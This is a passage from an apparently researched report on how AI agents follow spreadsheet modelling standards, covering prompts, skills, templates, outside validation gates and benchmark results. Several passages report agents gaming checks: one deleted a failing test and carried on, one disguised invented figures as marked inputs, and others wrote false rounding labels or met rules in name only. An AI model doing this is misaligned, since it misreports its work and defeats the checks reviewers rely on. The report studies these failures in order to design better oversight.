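The main support for the professional standards is therefore the experience of the people who use them. Panko doesn't accept experience as evidence. He argues that people notice few of their own mistakes and remember the ones they fixed, so a modeller who adopts a new rule can't reliably tell whether it helped. In one study of drivers, the researchers worried that pressing the wrong pedal would be too rare to measure, but it happened about once an hour.

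Panko wants modellers to reject any rule that nobody has rigorously tested, as they would an untested medicine. A rule can also have side effects, because it adds work for someone who is already overloaded. He recommends testing. Panko (2007) reports in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* that programmers spend 25% to 40% of their development time on testing, while spreadsheet developers in industry hardly ever do it. In his experiment on inspecting spreadsheets, people working alone found 63% of the errors and teams of three found 83%.

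His argument against experience is strongest for people who judge their own models. A firm that reviews other people's models sees hundreds of errors that the builders missed, and learns which layouts make errors hard to find. That experience is some evidence, but such firms often sell training in the same methods, and they mostly see models that somebody thought worth reviewing.

Practitioners can object that an hour-long test with students doesn't capture what a standard is for. A model for a toll road may pass between several teams over many years, and the benefit of a familiar layout comes when someone new to the model has to change it. When McKeever and colleagues presented their first study to other spreadsheet specialists, some questioned whether it reflected how people use names in practice.

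The reply is partly right, because correctness on the first day is clearly too narrow a test. An older survey that McKeever and colleagues cite found that people had modified over 85% of spreadsheets after first putting them to use, and had updated them seven times on average. The objection to novices is weaker, because experience seems to reduce errors less than people expect. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports a comparison that found no significant difference in error rates among undergraduates, MBA students with little spreadsheet experience and MBA students with at least 250 hours of it. But 250 hours of general spreadsheet work is not the same as years of practice with one standard.

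Structure looks most useful in the two experiments that resemble a handover. Rajalingham and colleagues' readers found far more errors in a structured model that somebody else had built, and Kulesz and Zitzelsberger's weak trend appeared only when new people changed the spreadsheets. So the practitioners may well be right that structure helps most when a model changes hands. They could test this better than anyone else, by counting the errors that reviewers find in a firm's models before and after it adopts a standard.

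### What could carry over to agents

Some of the human results depend on limits that software doesn't share. Panko describes a task in which students had to estimate the cost of building a wall with crews of two, working three eight-hour days. Omissions made up 53% of the errors, nearly all because someone forgot the crew size, the days or the hours. He attributes this to overloaded memory. Inspectors of program code also have to stop after about an hour, because they find far fewer errors once they tire. A Python loop can copy a formula across 120 months without a lapse of attention, so a rule that mainly protects people from such lapses may do less for an agent.

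The effort involved also differs between people and agents. FAST's many short rows are slow to build by hand, and Grossman and Özlük thought that a modeller needed practised keyboard shortcuts to do it efficiently. An agent can add another 200 rows of links with a few more lines of code. Names may also be less of a burden for an agent, since a program can look up every name at once. The student experiments can't show whether an AI model would confuse GAPSecWages with GAPSupWages.

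Other findings depend on the workbook, so they should hold for any builder, human or AI. A tax rate hardcoded in a formula goes out of date no matter who typed it, and small error rates add up over a long chain of calculations.

Janvrin and Morrison's diagrams reduced wrong links but not conceptual errors, which is probably the result that matters most for agents. In one experiment that Panko describes, 23% of errors were mechanical mistakes such as pointing to the wrong cell, 45% were errors of logic and 31% were omissions. A layout rule that removed every mechanical mistake would have left more than three-quarters of the errors. If agents make fewer mechanical mistakes than people do, such a rule would prevent even fewer errors.

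## How can a standard be imposed on an agent?

The example company's five-line house standard is short enough to put in a prompt, which is the easiest way to give it to an agent. This is also the weakest method, because nothing happens if the agent breaks a rule. Stronger methods leave less to the agent. A template already contains the formulas, a recalculation tool returns errors, and a separate program can reject a faulty workbook. In the strongest method, ordinary software writes the workbook and the agent never edits the cells.

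### Instructions in the prompt

Putting a rule in an agent's prompt does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. Lu and colleagues gave all their agents the same rules and called them "not negotiable". Every forecast number had to be a live formula, the balance sheet had to balance without a plug, and typed inputs had to be blue. One agent, running on the AI model Step 3.7 Flash, typed other current assets of 500 and other non-current assets of 5,000 into every year of a balance sheet, past and future. Neither figure appeared in the data it had received, but both were in blue, so they looked like properly marked inputs.

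An agent still needs a prompt for anything it couldn't guess. Poeltl and colleagues gave every agent a short file of standards, written like a firm's internal guidelines, to settle matters such as sign conventions. They did not disclose the grading criteria to the agents.

Some products store such instructions permanently. Microsoft's *Personalize Copilot in Excel* describes preferences that apply from the next prompt onwards, and recommends keeping each one short and specific. Its examples mostly concern appearance, such as date formats and table styles, so the yellow background for inputs would suit this feature better than the rule about interest.

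### Reusable instruction files

A skill is a text file, usually named SKILL.md, that contains instructions for an agent on how to do one type of task. Anthropic publishes its finance skills as editable files, so a firm can add its own formatting standards. According to Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel built for the era of frontier finance* (2026), Copilot can build a three-statement model by following a skill the user has saved in OneDrive.

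Copilot can also read rules from a sheet in the workbook named .Rules. Excel University's *Copilot Rules and Skills in Excel* explains that these rules apply to that workbook only, while a skill is for a process that can be run in any workbook. Conventions for signs and colours probably belong in the workbook, where the next person to open the file will also find them.

A skill has no effect unless the agent loads it. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* explains that Codex first sees only each skill's name, description and location, and loads the full text when it decides to use that skill. This list gets roughly 2% of the text the AI model can take in at once, and Codex shortens the descriptions if there are many skills. A standard with a vague description might therefore never load. Users can avoid this by calling the skill by name. In Copilot, they do this with an @ sign, according to Microsoft's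 *Use skills with Copilot in Excel to complete repeatable tasks*.

Nous Research's *3 Statement Model* shows how much such a file can ask for. It is a skill for the company's Hermes agent, adapted from one of Anthropic's, and it tells the agent to stop five times and wait for the user's approval:

1. After identifying the template's sheets and sections.
2. After entering the historical figures.
3. After projecting the income statement and running its subtotal checks.
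4. After building the balance sheet, with the balance check for every period.
5. After building the cash flow statement, with the cash tie.

At the third stop in the example company, a person would see tax of 16 beside profit before tax of 70, with only nine rows to read. The subtotal checks would pass, so the person would have to notice the mistake. The skill only requires that the tax logic be "appropriate". Anthropic's *audit-xls*, a skill for reviewing finished workbooks, is more useful here because it has the agent compare tax with pre-tax income times the tax rate.

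At the fourth stop, the agent has to show that the balance sheet balances before it builds the cash flow statement, but closing cash comes from that statement. The check can work in a template that already contains the cash flow formulas. A model built from scratch can pass only if the agent calculates cash as a plug, and the skill's own summary mentions "the plugs that make cash and retained earnings tie".

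Instruction files can also contain ordinary mistakes. Nous Research's *Excel Author*, a companion skill, includes an example test labelled "BS balances" whose formula subtracts three cells on the income statement sheet instead of the balance sheet, though a later example refers to the correct sheet. In the skill's sample table of share values, each discount rate is typed directly into the formulas, a fault that Anthropic, in its review skill, tells agents to look for. An agent that copies these examples will repeat the faults in every model it builds.

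The two Nous Research skills also contradict three of the five lines in the example company's house standard. They call for named ranges wherever one sheet refers to another, a circular interest calculation that Excel solves by repeated calculation, and no yellow backgrounds. A firm that installs a ready-made skill and adds its own rules therefore has to read both, delete whatever conflicts and state which document takes priority. That takes an experienced modeller some hours, and the five stops take more of the modeller's time on every model.

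### Prepared templates

With a template, a person writes and tests the formulas once, and the agent fills in the inputs. As long as the formulas stay unchanged, the tax row uses profit before tax and every period uses the same formulas as the first. The agent can still enter a wrong number, or a right one with the wrong sign or unit.

*XLSX*, Anthropic's general spreadsheet skill, warns that openpyxl, the Python library agents commonly use for Excel files, can open a workbook with calculated values in place of its formulas. If the agent then saves the file, every formula is permanently replaced by a typed number, although the sheet looks the same.

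A short program can compare the template's formulas before and after the agent's work to check that only input cells have changed. This is a better safeguard than locking the formula cells in Excel, because openpyxl doesn't enforce the locks, so an agent using it can still overwrite the formulas.

Templates are expensive to build, and each one fits only certain companies. A bank's debt is part of how it does business, so Lu and colleagues did not apply their criteria for working capital, fixed assets and the usual cash flow valuation when grading models of banks. An agent with only a manufacturer's template would have to use it for a bank despite the poor fit, or change the formulas and lose the template's guarantee.

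### Recalculation after each edit

Agents that write formulas through Python need a tool that recalculates the workbook. Anthropic's spreadsheet skill makes this step mandatory. A script recalculates every formula in LibreOffice, then returns the number of errors and up to 100 cell addresses for each error type. The agent corrects the errors and runs the script again. A similar skill for Codex, *spreadsheet*, as copied in the mcp.directory catalogue, requires recalculation only "whenever possible".

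If the harness requires a clean recalculation, the workbook will contain no visible error codes. But according to Anthropic's skill, a clean recalculation shows only that the formulas produce values, and a reference to the wrong row gives an error-free file with wrong numbers. The formula that taxes operating profit would therefore pass this check.

The error count can also miss failures. Some newer Excel functions, such as FILTER, return a block of cells. When an agent writes such a function through openpyxl, newer versions of LibreOffice fill only the top-left cell, and the script still reports zero errors. Anthropic's skill bans these functions.

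Lu and colleagues let the agents decide whether to recalculate, and they did so for at least 41% of the workbooks they completed. Agents that recalculated in fewer than half of their tasks produced an unbalanced balance sheet 32.2% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the others. Using the recalculation tool may explain part of this difference, but better agents may also recalculate more often. Claude Sonnet 5 always recalculated, and 40% of its balance sheets still didn't balance. In one task it found a gap that grew to about $60 billion, searched for the cause and ran out of turns.

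### Gates that run outside the agent

A tool that reports an error can't make the agent act on it. The agent that built the unbalanced workbook that met 96% of the grading criteria had included a sheet of checks that would have shown FAIL. It never recalculated the sheet, and delivered a model of a telecoms company that was out of balance by $83 billion to $96 billion. Another agent wrote a test of row consistency into its script, but when the test failed, the agent deleted it and carried on with a wrong constant.

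A gate avoids both problems if it runs after the agent has finished, in code that the agent can't change. GAUGE, the benchmark that Lu and colleagues built, has eight. Each one sets an upper limit on the workbook's score out of 100:

| Failure | What triggers the gate | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Balance sheet doesn't balance | The gap exceeds 0.1% of total assets in any forecast period | 40 |
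| Cash doesn't tie | Closing cash differs between the two statements, or the cash flows differ from the change in cash, by more than 0.5% in any period | 45 |
| Divisions don't add up | Their revenue or operating profit differs from the company's total by more than 1%, with no reconciling line | 55 |
| Hardcoded forecast | Under 90% of the cells in the forecast area are formulas | 50 |
| Use of later information | A forecast depends on data from after the task's date | 35 |
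| Missing source | An assumption cites a cell that is empty or doesn't exist | 50 |
| Unresolved circular formula | An error shows, or the interest calculation can't finish | 60 |
| Broken step from the value of the business to the value of its shares | The step is missing, subtracts net cash, or ignores large claims of other investors | 60 |

If several gates fire, the lowest limit applies:

final score = the smaller of (score before gates, lowest limit triggered)

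The telecoms workbook scored 69.6 before the gates and 40 after. Most gates also limit the score for the part of the work they concern. Without such limits, good labels and a tidy layout could make up for a balance sheet that doesn't balance. A firm could use the same tests to refuse delivery, as GAUGE does in extreme cases. Its software rejected ten workbooks because they had fewer than 12 forecast formulas, and seven of the ten had none.

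The tolerances determine which errors pass the gate. In the example company, 0.1% of total assets is about 0.4, so the gate catches the gap of 20 from the reversed receivables movement. For the telecoms company, with assets of roughly $390 billion, a gap of $300 million would pass. Machine-built models hardly need a tolerance that wide. In one that Lu and colleagues examined closely, the largest gap was 0.000000000000002% of assets. A firm could set a far tighter limit, with perhaps a small allowance for rounded historical figures.

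The formula gate is looser still. The workbook with the invented assets had formulas in 233 of its 269 forecast cells, or 86.6%, so the gate fired. If the agent had turned ten of the 36 typed numbers into formulas, the workbook would have passed with the other 26 still typed. A single 14 typed over the tax formula is far too little to trigger the gate.

None of the eight gates would catch tax on operating profit or operating costs of 330. The "other assets" plug of −20 would also pass the gates, because GAUGE leaves plugs to an LLM judge, a language model that grades the workbook against written criteria. Missing a plug matters more if a firm sends rejected workbooks back to the agent, because adding one is the quickest way to pass a balance gate. The same outside program should therefore run a roll-forward check on every balance sheet line.

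A gate can be faulty too. GAUGE's test for missing sources originally required every number in the agent's accompanying memo to appear in its list of assumptions. The test flagged 77% of workbooks because memos also quote results. Lu and colleagues narrowed it and rescored everything. Even a well-designed gate needs a programmer to maintain it and workbooks whose sheets and labels it can recognise.

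### Why good models failed the gates

Lu and colleagues originally intended that twelve professional models from brokers, firms that publish research on shares, should never trigger a gate. In a May 2026 test, the models triggered the gates for balance, hardcoding and circular formulas because of their layout and data links, not their quality. Links to financial data services showed #REF! outside the broker's own system, and the program couldn't match the rows in sheets that combined several statements. The brokers had also typed legitimate assumptions into the forecast area, so formulas made up 92% to 94% of it.

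That share fell short of the 95% the test required. It would pass under the published trigger of 90%, so the stricter threshold caused this part of the failure, but the other two causes would remain.

Lu and colleagues kept the limits and instead tested the gates on workbooks with the required layout. A clean workbook passed all eight gates, and one with a real imbalance failed the balance gate. They argue that the gates suit the task because it specifies the layout and asks for a clean file. An agent can produce eleven sheets with exact names with almost no effort, so the strictness seems fair.

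The results for people suggest that the gates partly measure conformity. Senior analysts working to the same specification triggered at least one gate in 17% of their completed models, against 10% for the best agent, although the analysts' models scored far higher overall. Lu and colleagues attribute the agent's lower rate to the precision of generated files. But students triggered gates in 74% of their models and junior analysts in 55%, and this steep decline with experience suggests that the gates measure more than formatting.

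If the program running the balance gate finds the right rows for total assets, liabilities and equity, a 5% gap between assets and the sum of the other two is an error in any layout. If it can't find those rows, a failure means only that the layout is unfamiliar. A firm's gate should therefore report "could not read" separately from "failed" and send the unread workbooks to a person. GAUGE's criteria don't include a "could not read" outcome for the balance sheet.

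Strict gates are therefore reasonable when an agent builds a workbook from scratch to a known layout. They work much less well when an agent edits a broker's existing model, because the model would fail before the agent had changed anything. In that case, the gate should compare the workbook before and after the edit and report only new failures.

### Generating the workbook from a structured source

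The last method removes the spreadsheet from the agent's work. Primer's *Best AI Tools for Financial Modeling* (2026) describes the company's own product, in which the agent builds the model in a database with purpose-built tools. The tools show the agent whether its formulas work and give hints when one doesn't resolve. Ordinary software then converts the result to Excel the same way every time.

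Primer doesn't explain the conversion in detail, but the principle is simple. Suppose the database stores this for the example company:

tax = profit before tax × tax rate, in $000, every year

The converter turns this into =E7*$B1 and copies it across the row, with the label, unit and colour that the house standard requires. No year can have a different formula, no dollar sign can go missing, and no typed 14 can replace the calculation. If the converter takes the labels from the same records, each label will match the figure it describes. But if the agent stores tax as operating profit times the tax rate, the converter will write the wrong formula, correctly formatted, in every year.

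Primer is a vendor, and its evidence is thin. It added its own workbook to a public test in which AI tools had built a three-statement model of Apple. It then had GPT-5.5 Pro judge all the workbooks, and its own came first. The test covers a single company, the rival workbooks were three months older, and no independent person graded Primer's entry. Primer told the judge to ignore differences in available data. It says the judge found fewer places where its model was forced to balance, as one would hope from this method, but the post gives no error count.

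Primer also objects to the whole approach of this section, arguing that Excel was designed to be easy for people and that its formulas and cells can get in an agent's way. Many modelling rules were also designed for people. FAST limits a formula to the length of a thumb because a person has to read it, but an agent may not need that limit while building a model. The extra rows of links that FAST requires also give the agent more places to make mistakes.

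A person still has to read the model and answer for it, and an investment committee can't question a database that none of its members can read. Poeltl and colleagues point out that spreadsheets are a means of communication as well as calculation. Anthropic tells users of its finance skills to have a qualified professional review the analysis before anyone bases a decision on it.

This reply justifies rules for the workbook that people receive, but it doesn't require the agent to work in Excel. The objection and the reply are therefore compatible if the converter is reliable. A firm can test a converter thoroughly once, which it can't do for a new script that an agent writes for each model. But a mistake in the converter would affect every workbook it produces.

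Building the converter is expensive, and unusual deals may not fit the database. Also, if a reviewer corrects the tax formula in the Excel file, the database still holds the old rule, and the next export will bring the error back. The firm has to either make all corrections in the database, which the reviewer may not know how to use, or stop exporting once people start editing the workbook.

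## Do agents follow the standards when told to?

Agents that receive a written standard follow most of its rules but rarely all. The most detailed evidence comes from the benchmark MBABench-2.0 (Poeltl et al., October 2026), which gave over 20 agents the same house standards and 101 modelling tasks. Nearly every agent marked its inputs in blue, used live formulas and added a sheet of checks, but the best agent passed only 16% of the tasks.

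### What the agents had to do

Finance experts wrote every task from scratch. The agent starts with a workbook that contains instructions, assumptions, a list of questions with empty answer cells, and sometimes supporting data such as past accounts. The agent has to build the model that produces the answers. The tasks range from rent-or-buy comparisons to full company forecasts, and the longest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours.

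The house standards are about 750 words long. They assume ordinary professional practice and mainly cover the points on which firms differ. Some of them would change the example company's model. Operating costs would appear as −380 on every sheet, whereas FAST would show them as 380 on the calculation sheets. Yellow would mean "unfinished", but the example company's standard reserves it for inputs.

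Each agent combined one of eight AI models with one of four kinds of harness:

- the vendor's own web product, such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude Cowork
- a coding tool, either OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code
- an Excel add-in from OpenAI or Anthropic
- a simple harness that the researchers built, with 21 spreadsheet tools

Every agent tried each task once. The roughly 2,000 attempts cost more than $57,000 in AI usage.

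### Why a workbook can score 90 and fail

There are 129 hidden grading criteria in 12 categories. Of these, 93 apply to every task, and the rest, such as the rules on circular formulas, apply only where relevant. Fixed rules test 20 of the criteria, and an LLM judge assesses the other 109.

To pass, a workbook must answer every question correctly and stay within a limit on violations at each level of importance:

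| Importance | Criteria | Violations allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra important | 12 | 1, but never a wrong answer | One sign convention throughout |
| Highly important | 41 | 2 | Blue font for inputs |
| Important | 52 | 3 | Negative numbers in parentheses |
| Not absolutely crucial | 24 | 2 | Print areas set |

The limits allow for mistakes by the judge, which wrongly flags about 1.8% of the criteria that a workbook meets. If a single flag meant failure, a perfect workbook would pass with a probability of only:

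(1 − 0.0182)¹⁰⁹ ≈ 14%

With the limits, the probability rises to about 95%.

The separate limits have odd effects, though. A workbook with correct answers fails if it lacks print areas, page breaks and named inputs, because these are three violations at the lowest level. Another workbook could break eight rules, including the one on consistent signs, and still pass.

We don't know how many professionals would pass. Poeltl and colleagues decided against a human baseline because the result would depend on the modellers' experience, how much time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work. The benchmark's reference solutions can't serve as a baseline either, because their authors built them to get the numbers right and may have left out documentation that the house standards require. The 16% therefore doesn't show that agents comply less well than people.

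Poeltl and colleagues also report an average score, which makes the agents look much better. Each criterion has a base weight of 12, 5, 2 or 1, depending on its importance, and each category has a fixed share of the 100 points:

points for a criterion = base weight ÷ total base weight in the category × the category's share

The flexibility category, for example, has 6.5 points and a total base weight of 28. A timeline that users can extend has a base weight of 12, so it earns 12 ÷ 28 × 6.5, or about 2.8 points. Nine criteria that the starting file already largely meets count for 35% of their base weight. An agent that gets a final answer wrong can't pass, but it loses only about 10 points.

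An untouched starting file would score around 50, because many criteria give points for the absence of faults. The file has no macros, hidden sheets or broken formulas, and its inputs already have labels and units.

Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, averaged 90.1 in Claude Code at its highest reasoning setting but passed eight of the 101 tasks (7.9%), according to Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, a collection of leaderboards. At the lowest reasoning setting, it averaged 86.9. A buyer who saw only these averages could easily conclude that the workbooks were nearly ready to use.

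### Which rules agents keep and which they break

Poeltl and colleagues also looked closely at the work of the 14 main agents. The table sorts the clearest patterns by how well the agents kept each rule and whether the house standards mentioned it:

| | Usually kept | Often broken |
|---|---|---|
| In the house standards | Inputs in one place; consistent signs and units; a sheet of checks with a master flag; blue inputs; nothing hidden | Timelines that users can extend; green for links to other sheets; working validation of inputs; page breaks; short formulas on hard tasks |
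| Not in the house standards | Live formulas; correct dollar signs in references; roll-forwards; thousands separators; bold totals | Negative numbers in parentheses; headings that stay visible while scrolling; columns wide enough for their numbers |

The rules that agents followed well mostly concern the parts that any financial model should have. Agents still included these parts on the hardest tasks, with proper roll-forwards and rows of checks, although some of those checks may be poor.

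Under the house standards, one labelled date controls all the others in a model's timeline. In the example company's model, the start year would sit in one cell and each column heading would add a year to the one before. A user could then start the forecast a year later by changing that cell. If an agent types 2027, 2028 and so on into the headings, the user has to retype every heading and find every formula that depends on a particular year.

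Agents seldom made this mistake on easy tasks but often did from medium difficulty upwards. On the ten-year daily forecast task, 11 of the 14 agents outside the researchers' own harness built a timeline that was hard to change. One of them was Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork, the only agent to answer all 130 questions correctly. It had hardcoded the dates and the ten-year length, and its model broke when important inputs changed substantially. These were two ultra important violations, and the limit was one, so the agent failed.

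Some agents made their timelines flexible by filling in far more periods than the task needed. In one workbook, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model running in ChatGPT for Excel, built a schedule with 5,200 periods, of which only 180 were active. The formulas for yearly totals searched all 5,200. Such a workbook is easy to extend but slow to recalculate.

**Colours.** Nearly every agent included a colour key but did not always follow it. Under the house standards, the tax formula =E7*$B1 would be black, and a link to another sheet, such as =Inputs!B1, would be green. Agents often switched between black and green partway along a row, even though its formulas were all of the same kind. A reviewer who trusts the key would then look on another sheet for a calculation that is on the current one.

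A short program could correct most of these colour errors, because it can identify references to other sheets by their exclamation mark. The firm would first have to choose a colour for formulas that refer to both their own sheet and another, such as =E7*Inputs!$B$1, because the house standards don't clearly cover them.

**Input validation.** Excel can reject an impossible entry, such as a tax rate of 2,000%, if the modeller sets limits for the cell and leaves the error warning on. Agents in the web products and most agents in coding tools set the limits but turned the warning off, so the cells accept anything. The Excel add-ins left the warning on but either set no limits or used only drop-down lists.

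Agents sometimes wrote negative numbers with a minus sign (−380) where the grading criteria required parentheses, as in (380). Poeltl and colleagues say that public standards leave this convention to each firm, but their own house standards don't mention it. An agent could have guessed the rule from common practice in finance, but breaking it is weak evidence that agents ignore instructions.

The same doubt applies to named cells. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model behind the top-ranked agent, never named any. The house standards say only that names are "reserved for a handful of global inputs", which reads more like a limit than a request. The benchmark counts the absence of names as a fault, but a reviewer trained in FAST would approve of it, and the experiments with students gave that view some support.

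On harder tasks, agents also packed more logic into each cell. The house standards mention a "3-clause rule", under which a modeller should split any formula that nests functions more than about three deep. Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork solved one hard debt task correctly, but with nested formulas across roughly 150,000 cells. Agents also added explanatory notes less often as the tasks got harder, even though a reviewer would need them most on hard tasks.

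Agents sometimes broke even plain prohibitions. The house standards forbid merged cells, which can interfere with sorting and copying. Grok 4.6, made by SpaceXAI, routinely merged them, and one of its workbooks had 30 merged ranges on the cover alone.

### When an agent copies the wording of a rule

The standards' rule on rounding seems to have caused mistakes. The rule is to state the rounding convention beside the figures, and its example is "$mm, rounded to $0.01mm". Several agents, including Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled whole sheets "rounded to $0.01" when they had only set the cells to display two decimals. In one Fable workbook, none of the 12,483 formulas under such a label rounded anything.

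Such a label is false, and it can mislead somebody who adds up the displayed figures and gets a slightly different total. But actually rounding every figure would have broken another criterion, which requires full precision until the final answer. Grok 4.6, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 avoided both faults by writing that figures were "shown to" a given precision.

The agents that got it wrong probably copied the example. Whoever writes a house standard should check its sample text as carefully as its rules, because an agent may copy that text into every workbook. "Shown to $0.01mm; full precision kept in the cells" would have been a better example.

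The disabled warnings are similar. The house standards say that key inputs "carry data validation", and a cell with limits but no warning does technically carry it. A rule that describes the result is harder to satisfy in name only:

- Weak: "Key inputs carry data validation."
- Better: "If a user types a tax rate above 100%, Excel must reject it."

A firm can also test the second version automatically.

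### Did the written standards make a difference?

MBABench-2.0 can't show how much the house standards improved the workbooks, because every agent received them. An agent might use blue inputs because the standards asked for them or because many financial models in its training data have them.

In the table, agents followed some unwritten rules, such as using roll-forwards, and broke some written ones, so writing a rule down was neither necessary nor sufficient for agents to follow it. Writing a rule down may still help, because the house standards mainly cover points on which firms differ, and an agent would probably break such rules more often if it weren't told them.

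Following the more unusual rules is better evidence that agents used the standards, because they would be unlikely to do so by chance. The house standards require Arial 10 throughout and ask for an owner and a date beside every assumption that rests on judgment. GPT-6 in ChatGPT Pro changed the font to Arial 10 on all the sheets it built, and both it and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code added owners and dates to their judgments. Both agents therefore seem to have read the file and applied at least some of it.

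A direct test would give the same agents the same tasks with and without the standards. Repeating all 101 tasks without the standards would cost roughly $3,000 for one agent, plus grading, at the benchmark's average of about $28 an attempt. A firm about to write a long standard for its agents could sensibly start with a smaller version of this test, using ten of its own past models.

Such a test should also grade the two groups on rules that the standards don't mention. A long list of formatting rules might improve the formatting but leave the agent with less attention for the calculations.

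### The same AI model in different products

GPT-6 Astra passed 16 tasks (15.8%) in Codex but only eight (7.9%) in ChatGPT, according to Snorkel AI's leaderboard. With one attempt per task, the margin of error on this gap is roughly nine percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance. Poeltl and colleagues also report a large gap between Fable 5.1's pass rates in Claude Code and in Claude for Excel.

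The habits that recur across many workbooks are more convincing than the pass rates:

| AI model | Better compliance | Worse compliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex: validation warnings on, accurate rounding labels, timelines controlled by one date | ChatGPT: warnings off, false rounding labels, some timelines of fixed length |
| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code and Claude Cowork: sources for inputs, notes on formulas, names for key inputs | Claude for Excel: few notes, blue and green text in the wrong cells |
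| Opus 5 | Claude Cowork: named inputs, spare rows inside totals, timelines controlled by one date | Claude for Excel: a contents list without links, often no print areas |

The share of correct final answers varied much less between the commercial products. In Claude for Excel, for instance, the Claude models were about as accurate as in Claude Cowork, but their workbooks were less well documented and less polished. The choice of product therefore seems to affect how easily a person can review the financial model more than whether its numbers are right.

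Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and Claude Cowork was narrowly the most accurate model in the benchmark, but GPT-6 Astra in Codex passed twice as many tasks as Fable in Claude Code. Astra's lead must come largely from breaking fewer of the other rules.

In the Claude for Excel add-in, both Claude models tended to build one compact calculation, while in other harnesses they sometimes copied it many times. One valuation task has a circular formula, because the discount rate depends on the company's value and the value depends on the discount rate. In Claude for Excel, Fable 5.1 had Excel solve it by repeated calculation. In its other two harnesses, it wrote out the repetitions, using 30 copied rows in one and 41 in the other. The compact version has the advantage of leaving fewer formulas to check, but it comes with less explanation of how they work.

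Some habits come from the AI model and appear across products. Fable 5.1 wrote false rounding labels in all three commercial products, and GPT-6 Astra named no cells in either of the two that used it.

Poeltl and colleagues don't attribute the differences to any particular part of a harness, because the vendors don't disclose how their products work. The web products and add-ins also have no visible version numbers, so a vendor can change one without users noticing. A firm should therefore test its standard in the exact product its staff will use, and repeat the test from time to time. A good result for the same AI model in a coding tool is weak evidence of how well the Excel add-in will comply.

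### What has changed since spring 2026

Studies from earlier in the year found more basic failures. FrontierFinance, the April benchmark by Krumdick and colleagues, has 25 tasks in which an agent must find a company's published accounts, choose assumptions and build a complete model. Experts graded ten of these tasks, spending more than two and a half hours on each:

| Builder | Average score | Models that would have to be rebuilt from scratch |
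|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 77.2% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 2 of 10 |
| Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 outscored the human expert on three of the ten tasks. But both agents hardcoded values, and they often left out checks that the task required and departed from the usual layout. One agent needed a table showing how the result changed with two inputs. Instead of using Excel's built-in feature for this, it built about 88 hidden rows in white text, without proper labels. This broke the rule against hiding calculations and would make a mistake in those rows very hard to find.

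In May, the first version of *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in tasks taken from modelling competitions and a training course. In a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, Claude's web product calculated the results outside Excel and pasted them in as numbers. The values were correct, but nobody could trace them or update them with a new input.

*SpreadsheetArena* (March 2026) ranked 16 AI models by which spreadsheets people preferred, and also asked experts to assess the finance spreadsheets. Even highly ranked models did not reliably follow good practice in finance.

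By October, agents normally used live formulas and included sheets of checks. Some still typed in results, and the clearest cases were on the summary pages of weaker agents. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash produced one summary with 61 typed values and no formulas. A summary like this goes stale when the inputs change, which is dangerous because it is often the only page a busy manager reads, but the calculations behind it can still be updated and checked.

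It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from better AI models, because the tests differed in other ways. Krumdick and colleagues used a deliberately simple harness, while most of the October agents ran in commercial products. Krumdick and colleagues' agents also had to collect the data and choose assumptions, which gave them more opportunities to type a number into the wrong place. MBABench-2.0 supplies the assumptions on a separate sheet, so an agent starts with its inputs already separated from its calculations. The conventions were in a written file in October, whereas Krumdick and colleagues call the earlier ones implicit. People graded the ten FrontierFinance tasks, while an LLM judge graded most of the criteria in October.

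Scores on a single test compare AI models more cleanly, but only on accuracy. On Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark*, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 69.4% and the newer Fable 5.1 scored 76.7%. GPT-6 Astra scored 71.7%, five points below Fable, although it passed more tasks in MBABench-2.0. Better modelling and better compliance evidently don't always go together. Measuring progress in compliance would require running GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6 on the October tasks with the same house standards.

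## Are the numbers right when the structure is?

The numbers are usually right on easy tasks. On harder ones, agents still deliver complete and tidy workbooks, but more of the answers are wrong. In MBABench-2.0, the most accurate agent got every answer right on 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or above, and on nine of the 20 hard tasks (45%).

Poeltl and colleagues applied a strict standard, counting a workbook as wrong if even one answer was incorrect, missing or typed in as a number rather than calculated. If an agent had an independent 99% chance of getting each of 130 answers right, it would get all 130 right only 27% of the time. Most of the numbers in a "wrong" workbook may therefore be correct, but the person who receives it doesn't know which ones.

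A good structure hardly helps them decide. Suppose that 95% of the correct workbooks for hard tasks have live formulas, roll-forwards and a sheet of checks, and that 90% of the wrong ones do too. (These two figures are invented, but agents did keep up this structure on hard tasks.) If 45% of all the workbooks are correct, then among those with the good structure the share is:

0.45 × 0.95 ÷ (0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.90) ≈ 46%

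Seeing the structure should raise a reviewer's confidence by about one percentage point.

How hard a task is for a person doesn't fully explain the agents' errors either. Most agents were nearly perfect at well-known calculations, such as pricing bonds or comparing a budget with actual results, even in hard tasks. On one hard logistics task, every agent's answers were correct.

### What goes wrong

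Poeltl and colleagues examined every attempt with a wrong answer and identified its main cause:

| Main cause | Share of wrong attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying the full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgment | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash while an agreed credit line stays unused |
| Delivery and technical failures | 15% | Blank answer cells, or #NAME? errors after recalculation |
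| Implementation errors | 11% | Modelling 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| Missing sense checks | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

The misreadings can be very hard to see because the wrong numbers can look plausible. One task asked for the Canadian method of charging interest, which compounds twice a year. At 6% a year, this gives a monthly rate of 1.03^(1/6) − 1, or 0.494%. Some agents used simple interest, which gives 0.5%. On a $500,000 loan, the first month's interest would then be $2,500 instead of $2,469.

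Errors of judgment can reverse a conclusion. In another task, agents compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget that excluded it. If the budget was 200 and the company made a gross profit of 195 plus 10 of other income, the comparison would show it beating the budget by 5 when it had missed by 5. Both rows could be labelled "Gross profit" and contain valid formulas.

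The causes differ between stronger and weaker agents:

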